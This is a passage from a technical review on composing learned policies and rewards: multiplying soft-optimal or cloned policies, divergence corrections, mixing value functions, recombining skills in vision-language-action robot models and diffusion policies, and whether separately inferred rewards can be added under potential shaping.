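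The researchers ran each policy ten times on the real arm with a tower of blocks in the way. The stacking policy hit the tower every time but still stacked the block in three runs. The avoidance policy never stacked the block. The combined policy avoided the tower and stacked the block in all ten runs.

This is impressive, but the skills were easy to combine. The researchers had also rewarded the avoidance skill for moving towards the target block, so both skills mostly moved in the same direction. The researchers trained the skills on known rewards and added their Q functions. By the identity above, multiplying the two policies would have given the same behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test whether policies cloned from recordings are accurate enough to combine this way.

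### When the policies agree too early

The product of the policies is exactly the right policy for the sum of the Q functions, but that sum can be higher than any return the agent can collect, as in the corridor example.

An agent starts at a junction. The left path leads to a fork, with a red coin on one branch and a green coin on the other. The right path leads to a silver coin. On the red task, the red coin is worth 1 and the green coin is worth 0. On the green task, these values are swapped. The silver coin is worth 0.75 on both tasks. The episode ends at the first coin, and there is no discounting.

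At α = 0.1, each clone turns left at the junction 92 per cent of the time, so their product usually turns left too. But on an equal mixture of the two tasks, a red or green coin is worth only 0.5, and the agent should turn right for the silver coin. The clones disagree completely at the fork, but by then the agent can no longer choose the silver coin.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved a limit on this error. They measure disagreement between two policies in a state by the *Rényi divergence* of order ½,

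D = −2 log Σ_b √(π₁(b | s) · π₂(b | s)),

which is zero for identical policies and infinite for policies with no action in common. The averaged Q function is never too low, and it is too high by at most the discounted sum of these divergences along the path where the policies disagree most. The loss from following the combined policy has a similar bound, which adds up these possible errors along the path that policy takes. Haarnoja and colleagues say that the bound is probably quite loose, and they ask whether a correction could remove the error.

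Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found one. They proved that the true Q function of the mixture is

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a),

where the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σ_b π₁(b | s′)^w₁ · π₂(b | s′)^w₂ · exp(−C(s′, b)/α)].

C for turning left at the junction depends on the fork, where each clone takes its own coin with probability 0.99995 and the other coin with probability 0.000045. For each branch, the square root of the product of the two clones' probabilities is 0.0067, and the two branches add up to 0.0135. The correction is −0.1 × log 0.0135 = 0.43, which lowers the averaged value of turning left from 1.00 to 0.57. This is 0.5 for a coin plus 0.07 for the freedom to choose either one. Turning right keeps its value of 0.75 because there is no later choice where the clones differ. The corrected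 policy turns right 86 per cent of the time.

There is no reward in the formula for C. An agent with two soft-optimal policies, their temperature and a way to predict or sample the next state can work out the best policy for any weighted mixture of the two tasks. This is the strongest result in favour of policies, and we can see why it holds by rearranging the definition of a soft-optimal policy:

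α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The right-hand side is the demonstrator's reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, so the logarithm of a soft-optimal policy is a usable reward as long as the dynamics stay the same. Calculating C means solving a new reinforcement learning problem with w₁ · α log π₁ + w₂ · α log π₂ as the reward. The agent doesn't need to infer a reward first, but it still has to plan as it would for any new reward.

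The theorem covers positive weights that add up to 1. The same algebra works for negative weights, as in "red, avoid green", but the uncorrected sum may then be too low as well as too high.

Cloned policies are likely to have trouble with C because it depends on actions that demonstrators almost never take. The red demonstrator takes the green branch about once in 22,000 visits to the fork, so no realistic set of recordings would show how rare this is. If each clone puts the probability at 1 in 100, the correction falls to 0.16 and the agent turns left 71 per cent of the time. Hunt and colleagues avoided this problem by training their base policies on known rewards, with experience from all the tasks.

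### When the correction matters

Hunt and colleagues compared the corrected method with uncorrected addition and with generalised policy improvement (GPI), which scores old policies on the new reward. They used three pairs of tasks in an 8 × 8 grid world. In the first pair, one task rewarded going left and the other rewarded going right. In the second, the directions were left and up. In the third, which they call "tricky" and which resembles the junction, each task had its own full reward in one corner, and both tasks shared a smaller reward in the opposite corner.

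| Pair of tasks | Adding Q functions | GPI | Adding with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | poor | good | optimal |
| Left and up | good | less consistent | optimal |
| Tricky | poor | poor | optimal |

For left and right, the added policy fails to commit to a direction, while GPI follows one of the old policies. Adding works well for left and up, where the agent can easily do both at once by moving diagonally. In the tricky pair, the best policy is unlike either old policy, and GPI fails because the old policies seldom go to the shared corner.

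The researchers then built tricky tasks for four simulated bodies. The corrected method found the shared reward with all four, while adding without the correction failed with all four. GPI did badly with a point moving on a plane and with a jointed arm, but it succeeded with a jumping ball and almost always with a four-legged "ant". Its results depended noticeably on the temperature. For comparison, the researchers also trained a network that took the weights as an input and was trained on the rewards for every mixture. It solved the point task but did not learn a good policy for the ant.

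Unlike multiplication alone, the correction requires a separate estimate of C for each pair of policies, covering every weighting. Estimating C gets much harder with three or more policies, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may then be more practical. They also tried learning C only for equal weights and multiplying it by 4w₁w₂ for other weights. This shortcut would be exact for equally wide bell-curve policies if C did not vary with the action. It did nearly as well as the full correction on every task except the point task, where they had to combine it with GPI.

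Hunt and colleagues describe adding Q functions as optimistic, because it assumes the agent can earn both returns, and GPI as pessimistic, because it uses a lower bound on what the agent can earn. Liu and Ahmad extend this ranking to a third rule, which averages the values of the old policies on the new task, and they list it as an overestimate. That can't be right in general, because the average is never larger than the largest of those values, which is GPI's estimate, and GPI's estimate is never larger than the true value.

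### "Or" needs values

Multiplying the policies favors actions that suit both demonstrators. For "red or green", the agent should commit to whichever coin is better from where it stands, which requires a mixture of the policies instead of a product.

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, worked out the exact mixture for a special class of control problems. In this class, the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and pays a cost for departing from what would happen without control. The tasks share their dynamics, their running costs and their end states, and differ only in what each end state is worth. If the new task's end rewards are a soft maximum of the old ones,

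r(g) = α log Σₖ wₖ exp(rₖ(g)/α),

then the best policy is

π(· | s) = Σₖ mₖ(s) πₖ(· | s), with mₖ(s) proportional to wₖ exp(Vₖ(s)/α).

Todorov writes this with costs instead of rewards and α = 1. The rule works because exp(V/α) obeys a linear equation in these problems, so a weighted sum of the old solutions that is right at the end states is right everywhere. Todorov tested it on a model of a human arm with two possible targets. The combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something knocked the hand off course.

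The weights mₖ depend on V, and cloning does not learn V. If both goals are equally valuable from the agent's position, the two clones from the first table are mixed half and half, which gives (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). If the first goal is worth 0.2 more, for example because it is two steps nearer and each step has a reward of −0.1, then at α = 0.1 the first clone gets 88 per cent of the weight and the mixture becomes (0.54, 0.16, 0.30). Each clone could have the same probabilities in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from the clones which mixture to use.

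*Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) notes that, strictly speaking, the exact blend does not apply to methods that learn only a policy, because they leave the value function V unknown. An agent could recover V by adding up the logarithms of a clone's probabilities along a path, but only if it also knew the running costs and the goal's value. GPI needs values too, because it compares how well each old policy would do on the new task.

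Todorov's problems required known dynamics and a table of states. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to agents that choose ordinary actions and learn with neural networks. Their tasks again differ only at the end states, and the dynamics must be deterministic. The combined Q function is

Q(s, a) = α log Σₖ wₖ exp(Qₖ(s, a)/α).

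As the temperature falls to zero, the weights lose their influence and the formula becomes the plain maximum of the old Q functions. In a video game like the one that Nangue Tasse and colleagues later used, the researchers trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones, for 1.5 million steps each. An agent that followed the maximum of their Q values then took the shortest path to the nearest purple or blue object, with no further training.

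An earlier workshop version, *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018), also tried averaging for "and". Averaging the Q functions for "blue" and "square" closely approximated the policy for collecting the blue square, but the agent behaved suboptimally near the beige squares, which met only one of the two conditions. The same paper varied the weights for "beige square or purple circle" at a temperature of 1 to change how often the agent collected each object. The weights have no effect at a temperature of zero, so adjusting preferences this way requires some randomness in the policy.

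As in the Boolean task algebra, the dynamics must be deterministic because a maximum undervalues an action that leads at random to one of several acceptable goals. In van Niekerk and colleagues' example, the agent rejects an action that always reaches a purple or blue goal and picks one that fails a tenth of the time. Adding the Q functions gives the right choice here, because no goal is both purple and blue and there is no later decision on which the policies could differ. Multiplying two soft-optimal clones would also favour the action that always succeeds, so clones can solve some "or" tasks when only one decision remains.

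### Combining language models

The same identity applies to language models, which are policies over text. One common way to tune a model is to reward good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its starting version. If this training reaches its optimum, the probability of a complete answer y is

pₖ(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(rₖ(y)/β),

where p₀ is the starting model, rₖ is the reward for one preference, and β is the strength of the penalty, which plays the part of a temperature. Two models tuned from the same starting point with the same β can then serve any weighted mixture of their preferences:

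p(y) ∝ p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂ · p₀(y)^(1 − w₁ − w₂).

When the weights add up to 1, the starting model drops out and the formula is the product of policies again. The formula is exact because a complete answer is a single action and no decisions come after it.

But language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the obvious approach is to multiply the models' probabilities for each next token. This turns an answer into a long series of decisions, like the junction and the fork. Suppose one model tends to recommend beach holidays and the other mountain holidays, and each can give three answers when asked where to go.

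| Answer | Beach model | Mountain model | Combined as whole answers | Combined word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Visit Crete" | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| "Visit Norway" | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| "Try Madeira" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The exact combination of the two models favours Madeira, which has both beaches and mountains. Both models give "Visit" a probability of 0.8 as the first word, so combining them word by word does too. That leaves a choice between two places, each of which has a low probability under one of the models. The word-by-word combination leaves out Hunt and colleagues' correction, which here measures how closely the two models' predictions match for everything that might follow each token. Nobody can calculate this correction exactly for long answers, because there are too many possible continuations.

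Drawing complete answers from the beach model and weighting each one by √(p₂(y)/p₁(y)) gets closer to the exact combination. In a typical hundred draws, 79 answers are "Crete" with a weight of 0.11 each, 20 are "Madeira" with a weight of 1, and one is "Norway" with a weight of 8.9. The weighted shares match the exact combination, but they depend heavily on whether the single "Norway" is drawn. This problem gets worse as answers get longer and as the two models' most likely answers overlap less.

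## Imitation policies that recombine demonstrated skills

Multiplying clones requires a separate policy for each task and a user who chooses the weights. Most robot learning from demonstrations now uses one network, trained on recordings of many tasks and told in words which task to do. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Engineers usually start from a large pretrained VLA and fine-tune it to copy demonstrations from their own robot. The user can then ask for a task that nobody demonstrated just by writing a new instruction.

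### New instructions for familiar skills

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, tried this with four publicly released VLAs. The models had learned ten tasks in one simulated scene. Six of the tasks consisted of putting an object somewhere, such as a wine bottle on a rack or a bowl on a stove. The researchers recombined these parts into five new instructions, such as "put the wine bottle on the stove", and ran each one 150 times per model. The table gives percentages.

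| Model | Success on the six demonstrated tasks | Success on the five new tasks | Runs on new tasks that completed a similar demonstrated task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 58.4 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 | 41.2 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 | 46.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 64.8 |

The last column counts runs that ended in a demonstrated task with the same object or destination as the instruction. In one, π0.5 picked up the wine bottle as instructed and then put it on the rack. When given an empty instruction, π0.5 still performed demonstrated tasks, turning on the stove in one trial and putting the bowl on the plate in another.

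Yang and colleagues attribute this to a *vision shortcut*, in which the network infers the task from the images and largely ignores the words. They acknowledge that other causes may contribute. Their first benchmark shows how the shortcut can arise. A simulated robot picks up one of four coloured cubes and places it on one of four coloured plates. The demonstrations cover only the four matching pairs, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, and the other 12 pairs are held out. Whenever the robot picks up the blue cube in a recording, it places it on the blue plate. A policy that reads the plate's colour from the instruction and one that matches the plate to the cube therefore fit the recordings equally well, so the cloning loss does not favour either.

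Inferring a reward would not remove this ambiguity, because a reward for using the plate named in the instruction and a reward for matching colours explain the same demonstrations. The learner needs an extra assumption about how tasks divide into parts.

Yang and colleagues build that assumption into their training method, CRAFT. They treat a task as a fixed sequence of skills, each pairing an operation with an object or place. A separate vision-language model marks where each demonstration passes from one skill to the next. The VLA then learns two internal summaries, one of the skill from the images and the instruction, and one of the state from the images alone. The part of the network that controls the arm receives only these summaries.

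During training, CRAFT pairs a recorded image with an instruction for an undemonstrated combination. For example, the image might show the robot holding the blue cube while the altered instruction names the green plate. No recording shows the right movement for that image, but another recording shows the robot placing a green cube on the green plate. CRAFT combines the skill summary from the altered example with the state summary from that recording, and trains the network to produce that recording's movement. This teaches the skill summary to represent "place on the green plate" whatever cube the robot is holding. If the altered words concern only a later step, CRAFT trains the network to keep producing the movement recorded with the image.

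A second benchmark adds a button to press after placing the cube. Each of the three operations has two possible colours, which gives eight combinations. The researchers demonstrated two and held out six. The table shows the success rate on the held-out combinations, in per cent.

| Method | Two steps: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T | Three steps: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
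| Stronger weight on the instruction | 66.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 21.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Separate skills run in sequence | 25.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| CRAFT | 84.2 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 40.7 | 31.9 |

Standard fine-tuning succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on the demonstrated combinations, so high scores on familiar tasks barely predicted how a model would do on new ones. Splitting the demonstrations into single skills and running those skills in sequence helped surprisingly little, probably because every recording of "place on the green plate" still shows a green cube in the gripper, so the shortcut remains within that skill.

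CRAFT needed both kinds of altered instruction. With π0.5 on the two-step task, examples that changed only later steps gave 0.4 per cent success on new combinations, examples that changed the current skill gave 14.7 per cent, and the two together gave 84.2 per cent. On a real arm with the same cubes and plates, CRAFT completed 43 of 60 trials on new combinations, compared with 9 of 60 for standard fine-tuning. Both methods completed 19 of 20 trials on the demonstrated combinations.

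The method assumes that the order of operations never changes and that later steps do not affect what the robot should do now. The second assumption fails in the junction example, where the right first turn depended on which coins lay beyond it, and it can fail in ordinary manipulation too. Hanging a mug on a hook may require a different grasp from putting it on a shelf, and CRAFT would train the robot to ignore that difference.

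### Missing pairs of robot and task

In another kind of recombination, a robot has to perform a task demonstrated by a different robot. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on several robot arms and several tasks, covering every arm and every task but not every pairing. Their baseline is a shared policy that predicts each robot's own joint angles. The same joint angles move two arms to different places, so a recording from one arm cannot be used directly to control another.

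Li, Qin and colleagues use each arm's known geometry to convert a recorded command into the gripper's position, orientation and opening. They encode the command in a shared code and train a decoder for each arm to turn that code into joint angles that put its gripper in the same pose, provided the arm can reach it. The policy then learns to predict the shared code. The table shows success rates (%) for three base policies in two simulators.

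| Base policy | RoboTwin, held out: joint angles | RoboTwin, held out: shared code | RoboTwin, seen: shared code | ManiSkill3, held out: joint angles | ManiSkill3, held out: shared code | ManiSkill3, seen: shared code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17.0 | 33.6 | 97.4 | 3.1 | 35.9 | 79.7 |
| OpenWAM | 34.8 | 46.5 | 78.7 | 11.6 | 43.5 | 81.3 |
| FastWAM | 9.7 | 29.8 | 84.0 | 5.4 | 28.6 | 80.1 |

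The gains are consistent, but the policies still succeed only about a third to three fifths as often on missing pairs as on pairs they have seen. Translating commands between arms does not seem to be the main remaining problem. Training on gripper poses cut the average position error from 302 millimetres to about 4 when one arm's decoder interpreted another arm's actions, but success on missing pairs rose by only 9.5 points with OpenWAM and 8.6 points with FastWAM. The policy still has to recognise from its cameras when to approach, grasp and release in scenes where it has never seen this arm do this task.

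A simpler method, which predicts the gripper's pose and then solves for the joint angles, reached 41.5 per cent with OpenWAM and 25.2 with FastWAM, close to the 42.9 and 26.3 of learned decoders trained on gripper poses. Adding a geometric loss during policy training brought the full method to the figures in the table. Most of the benefit therefore appears to come from describing actions by where the gripper goes, which specifies what a movement should achieve while allowing the joint angles to differ between arms.

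### Joining pieces of different demonstrations

CRAFT needs to know the sequence of operations in advance. *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping* (Jacobson and Xue, 2026) presents a method that instead finds the pieces of a task in recordings. The test is a 3D maze with four diamonds behind locked doors, each of which needs a particular pair of keys. The agent must bring two diamonds to a barrel in a given order. Twelve ordered pairs of diamonds and three starting positions make 36 tasks. The learner received a successful demonstration of 18 of them and 120 recordings of typical mistakes on those same tasks. The other 18 were held out.

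The method, ZALT, looks for *hubs*, situations in which several demonstrations meet or split. Suppose one demonstration passes through hubs A, E, F, G and H, and another through B, E, D, K and P. An agent that starts at B can then follow the second demonstration to E and the first from E to H, a route nobody demonstrated. A policy trained to imitate the relevant segments takes the agent from each hub to the next. Another model learns from the demonstrations which hub tends to follow a given history of hubs, because an agent can open some doors only if it has already picked up the right keys.

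ZALT solved about 55 per cent of the 18 held-out tasks. The best of four baselines, which combined reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning, solved one, and the other three solved none. However, that baseline solved only two of the 18 demonstrated tasks, so it had learned little that it could recombine. ZALT's drop from 13 demonstrated tasks to about 10 held-out ones is a better measure of how much performance falls when skills must be recombined, though the comparison covers 18 tasks of each kind in a single maze.

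Dividing the task into segments also leaves fewer chances to fail. Routes on the new tasks took about 280 actions but only about 33 moves between hubs. If segments failed independently, 55 per cent success over 33 segments would mean each one succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. Raising overall success to 90 per cent would require a success rate of 99.7 per cent on each segment.

ZALT searches for the route whose least likely move has the highest probability, with a small penalty for each hub. A route with three moves of probability 0.5 therefore beats a route with one move of probability 0.2 and two certain ones, even though its total probability is lower (0.125 against 0.2). This makes sense because a probability of 0.5 may only mean that half the demonstrators turned left at that hub, in which case turning right is safe.

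When the researchers replaced these probabilities with a plain search over the connections between hubs, success fell to zero even on demonstrated tasks, because the agent tried routes such as opening the blue lock with the red key. Success also fell to zero when they removed the memory of whether the agent had picked up a key.

### Predicted effects and stated goals

ZALT uses the label on each recording to do part of the job of a reward function, which it never infers. The label gives the recording's goal and whether that goal was achieved. The search ends at a hub where someone achieved the requested goal, so the label works like a reward of 1 at the wanted end states, which is also how the Boolean task algebra describes a task. The negative logarithm of each move's probability serves as a penalty for that move.

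The labels also restrict which tasks a user can request. If no demonstrator delivered the green diamond and then the red one, no hub has that label and the search has no target. The held-out tasks therefore pair familiar goals with unfamiliar starting positions, and the agent never has to combine two familiar goals into a new one.

In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) let the user combine conditions to form new goals. Each skill is a cloned policy that generates the robot's next movements along with a forecast of which facts, such as "the door is open", will be true as it makes them. Given the goal and a hand-written description of what each skill requires and changes, an ordinary planning program works out which skills to run. The robot uses the forecasts to check whether each skill has had its intended effect.

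In their two-dimensional test world, a robot presses a button to open a door and then pushes a T-shaped and an L-shaped block into place. The researchers set a goal that covered only part of this demonstrated task, with the door open and the T-shaped block aligned. When they closed the door while the robot was working, the system detected the change, reopened the door and finished. On a real robot, demonstrations of packing four coloured cubes provided skills for packing any chosen subset, such as red and yellow. These are single examples, and the researchers report no success rate for new combinations. The new goals were shorter than the demonstrated tasks, which makes them an easier test than the mixed cube and plate colours.

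The reported scores are for single policies that learn a whole task. In the two-dimensional world, the policy with forecasts averaged 1.00 in its best configuration, compared with 0.83 for a policy that generated only movements. But on two manipulation tasks that were more realistic, the movement-only policy scored higher in three of four configurations. Forecasting effects is therefore useful mainly because a planner can read the forecasts, and it does not reliably improve the movements.

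A forecast effect is very close to a successor feature, though it is not itself a reward. In the corridor, the forecast for a skill that walks left from the start would be that "red coin collected" is false after one step and true after two. The change from false to true is the red feature, and discounting it by one step gives 0.9, the red entry of ψ for "go left". The goal that the user gives the planner corresponds to the preference vector w, but it can only specify which facts must hold, not that aligning the T-shaped block matters twice as much as aligning the L-shaped one.

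These methods don't need to infer a reward because the user states the goal in the same terms that describe the skills' effects. When the goal isn't stated, the agent has to infer it from the demonstrations. In *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent does this without copying a policy. A language model reads the demonstrations, writes a program to control the robot and improves it over a few practice runs.

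In each of 30 simulated tasks, the instruction asked for a goal that combined parts of two sets of demonstrations, neither of which showed that goal. The finished programs succeeded in 1,435 of 1,500 episodes, compared with 1,409 when the agent had only the instruction. The demonstrations mainly reduced the number of attempts the agent needed. Its first program worked at least once on 18 of the 30 tasks with demonstrations and on one task without them.

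Ten other tasks had instructions that often left the goal unstated, such as building a tower to an unspecified design. On these tasks, programs written with three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 episodes, while programs written without demonstrations never succeeded. In the four tasks where the demonstrations made a difference, the agent without them had mastered the movements but did not know what to build.

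### Adding the scores of diffusion policies

Two cloned skills can also run at the same time. Multiplying their action probabilities is simple when there are three possible actions, but a robot arm chooses from a continuous range. A *diffusion policy* generates a movement by starting with random numbers and removing estimated noise in many small steps. At each step, the noise estimate gives the *score*, the direction in which the logarithm of the probability rises fastest. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score of a weighted product of two policies is the weighted sum of their scores:

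s(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x).

A user can therefore combine two trained diffusion policies at run time by adding their noise estimates with suitable weights.

The result only approximates the product of the two policies. *CFG-Policy* (2026) points out that the sum gives the exact weighted product at every noise level, but that these products need not fit together into one valid denoising process. For example, the two bell curves from the discussion of policy products, a narrow one centred on 1 and a wide one centred on −1, have a product centred on 0.98. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both curves and then multiply them with a weight of one half each, the narrow curve loses most of its precision and the product is centred on 0.33. Adding the same noise to the original product would leave its centre at 0.98. A sampler that follows the added scores from high noise to none, without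 injecting fresh noise, produces samples centred on about 0.63.

*Learning to Be Different* (2026) describes policies whose components are trained together, with a loss computed only on their weighted sum. These components need not be meaningful policies by themselves, so they may not work in new combinations.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, tested run-time addition on pairs of policies that differed in network design or in the kind of images they used. They tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the weight with the highest success rate. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose by 2 to 8 percentage points over the better policy of each pair, and on six two-armed tasks by 5 to 7 points. A real robot placed bottles correctly in 13 of 20 trials with the combined policy, compared with 7 and 11 with the two original policies. The gains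 depended on the pair. When one policy never succeeded at a hammering task and the other succeeded 76 per cent of the time, the best mixture reached only 61 per cent.

The highest of several measured success rates also tends to overstate the true rate. With 200 trials and a true success rate of 60 per cent, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

In all these experiments, both parents had learned the same task. Cao and colleagues' theory explains why adding them helps in that case. If two networks estimate the same true score but make different errors, a weighted average can cancel some of the errors. This argument doesn't apply to policies with different aims, which have no true score in common. The experiments with logical operators fit this explanation. For one pair of policies with average success rates of 39 and 30 per cent, "and" raised the average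 to 65 per cent and "or" raised it to 64. The two operators should produce different behaviour when they combine different goals, but they are equivalent when both policies have the same goal.

According to *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), other work on robots composes data sources, kinds of sensor input, modes of behaviour or basic motion skills. *PoEM* (2026) comes closer to combining objectives, using language models and image generators. It takes policies trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards, fits the weights for a new reward on a small sample scored with that reward, and compares the combination with a policy trained on the new reward directly. This is the right comparison for a weighted mixture, but fitting the weights requires the new reward.

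### Blending inside one humanoid controller

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, combine behaviours inside a single policy. Their network compresses the description of a desired movement into a short code, which a decoder turns into joint commands. It learned in simulation by copying another policy, which had been trained by reinforcement learning with a detailed, hand-written reward for following human motions.

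For a roundhouse kick, the researchers calculated one code from the intended path of the robot's trunk and another from the intended positions of points on its body. With the first code the robot turned without raising its leg, and with the second it raised its leg without turning. With a code halfway between the two, it performed the whole kick. Both codes came from the same recorded kick, so blending them restored parts of one movement that each code had left out. The researchers show the blending by example and give no success rate.

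They also moved the code past the point the instruction specified, away from the code for no instruction. With a moderate step, the robot kept its balance after a butterfly kick that it had previously failed to land. On motions held out from training, the same step reduced the average position error from 61.1 to 59.0 millimetres, while a step four times as large raised it to 67.7. In a forward-backward model, the midpoint of two vectors represents the sum of two rewards, but a midpoint has no such meaning in this controller, so a user has to try a blend to find out what it does.

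### Preferences that no instruction expressed

Most of these experiments swap one part of a task, such as the plate, the robot or the starting position, or run known skills in a new order. Neither change requires the robot to weigh one preference against another. For example, the instruction "put the blue cube on the green plate" specifies both the cube and the plate, so a policy can follow it perfectly without deciding how much further to go for a blue cube than for a red one.

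Testing that ability would need demonstrators with different preferences and a new task that sets an exchange rate between them, such as one red coin for two green ones. The test would also need to vary the distances so that the best choice depended on the agent's position. Cao and colleagues varied the weights between policies, but they chose the weights that gave the highest success rate on one fixed task, so the weights reflected how much to trust each network rather than anyone's preferences.

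## Whether rewards inferred separately can be added together

An exchange rate such as "one red coin for two green ones" only makes sense if both rewards use the same unit. A designer who writes both rewards can ensure this, but a learner that infers them separately from the red and green demonstrators' recordings cannot, because many different rewards explain each set of recordings equally well.

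Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity is a problem only for some uses of a reward. An agent that only has to do the red task can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. An agent that will add the red reward to another reward needs a closer match, and how close depends on which changes to the red reward leave the optimal policies for the sum unchanged.

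### Shaping in a sum

The best-known change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is zero where an episode ends, and replace the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is a function of the state, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. The extra terms cancel along a trajectory, because each step adds γΦ(s′) and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy.

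Now suppose that a learner has inferred two rewards, each with its own unknown potential. Their weighted sum is

w₁[r₁ + γΦ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s)] + w₂[r₂ + γΦ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s)] = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂. This is the correct mixture plus a single shaping term, so weighted sums survive shaping, even with negative weights. The agent does have to use the same discount as the learner did for both rewards, since otherwise the terms no longer cancel.

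We can test this in the corridor by using each demonstrator's value function as the potential. The table shows the rewards for each step of the two routes from the start.

| Step | Red | Green | Shaped red | Shaped green | Larger of the two shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 | 0 |
| −1 to −2 (red coin) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.729 | 0 |
| 0 to +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 | 0 |
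| +1 to +2 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 to +3 (green coin) | 0 | 1 | −0.729 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the original, the shaped red reward gives nothing for the red coin and penalises every step away from it. The discounted sum of the two shaped rewards is −0.81 on the route to the red coin and −0.90 on the route to the green coin. The original returns were 0.90 and 0.81, so shaping has lowered both by 1.71, and the red route is still better by 0.09.

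Logical mixtures stop working when the rewards are shaped. "Red or green" takes the larger of the two rewards at each step. With the original rewards, this gives 1 for either coin, and the agent goes left from the start because the red coin is nearer. With the shaped rewards, it gives zero for every step in the corridor, since every step is the best choice for one demonstrator or the other. The agent then has no reason to collect any coin.

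"Red and green" takes the smaller of the two rewards and fails in a different way. No step collects both coins, so the smaller of the original rewards is always zero and the agent should be indifferent. But one of the two shaped rewards is always zero and the other is never positive, so the smaller of them equals their sum. The agent therefore walks to the red coin, as it would if the user had asked for an equal mixture.

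Taking the larger or smaller of two rewards is safe if both have the same shaping term, because the result then has that term too. This condition holds in the Boolean task algebra, where tasks have the same rewards except at their goals, but rewards inferred separately may have different shaping terms. Generalised policy improvement also takes a maximum, but it compares the values of several policies under one reward. Shaping lowers all of these values by the same Φ(s) in a given state, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

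These results tell us how to read the theorem behind ΨΦ-learning. Filos and colleagues prove that if the learner fits the recordings perfectly and its successor features are consistent with φ, then

φ · wₖ = rₖ/α + γΦₖ(s′) − Φₖ(s)

for each demonstrator k, with a potential Φₖ that may differ between demonstrators. A user can therefore add φ · w₁ and φ · w₂ without knowing either potential, but cannot safely take the larger of the two. The formula also divides the reward by the temperature α. The proof uses one temperature for all the demonstrators, and if their temperatures differ, addition does nothing to correct for it.

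### How much the recordings determine

Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a demonstrator who never makes a mistake fits any reward under which the same actions are best, however much or little better they are. In the corridor, the red demonstrator always goes left. A penalty of 5 for every step right would explain this, and so would a penalty of 0.01. If we add the first penalty to the green reward, the agent goes left. If we add the second, going right is worth 0.81 − 0.027 = 0.783 and going left is worth nothing, so the agent collects the green coin. We can't determine from the recordings which sum is correct.

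Soft-optimal demonstrators reveal more, because how often they choose a worse action shows how much worse it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any choice of value function V, exactly one reward explains a given soft-optimal policy:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

They also explain the result by counting. The corridor has four cells without a coin and two actions in each, so the reward consists of eight numbers. The policy gives only four independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each cell add up to 1. The other four, one for each cell, are free and are the values of V. If the temperature is known, this freedom amounts to potential shaping, so it does no harm when rewards are added.

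Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, so it can change in another way without affecting how the demonstrator acts, which they call *S′-redistribution*. Suppose an action leads to a red or a green coin with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either coin gives this action the same expected reward as 2 for red and 0 for green, so the demonstrator would behave identically. If we add another reward of 1 for green, the expected total is 1.5 in both cases, so rewards can still be added after this change too. However, the larger of the two rewards averages 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the change can alter the result of "or".

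Later work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for general state and action spaces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result back to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that pick out a single reward. If a normalisation is only a convention, the potential it selects need not be the true one. The resulting rewards can still be added, but they can't be relied on for taking the larger or smaller of two rewards.

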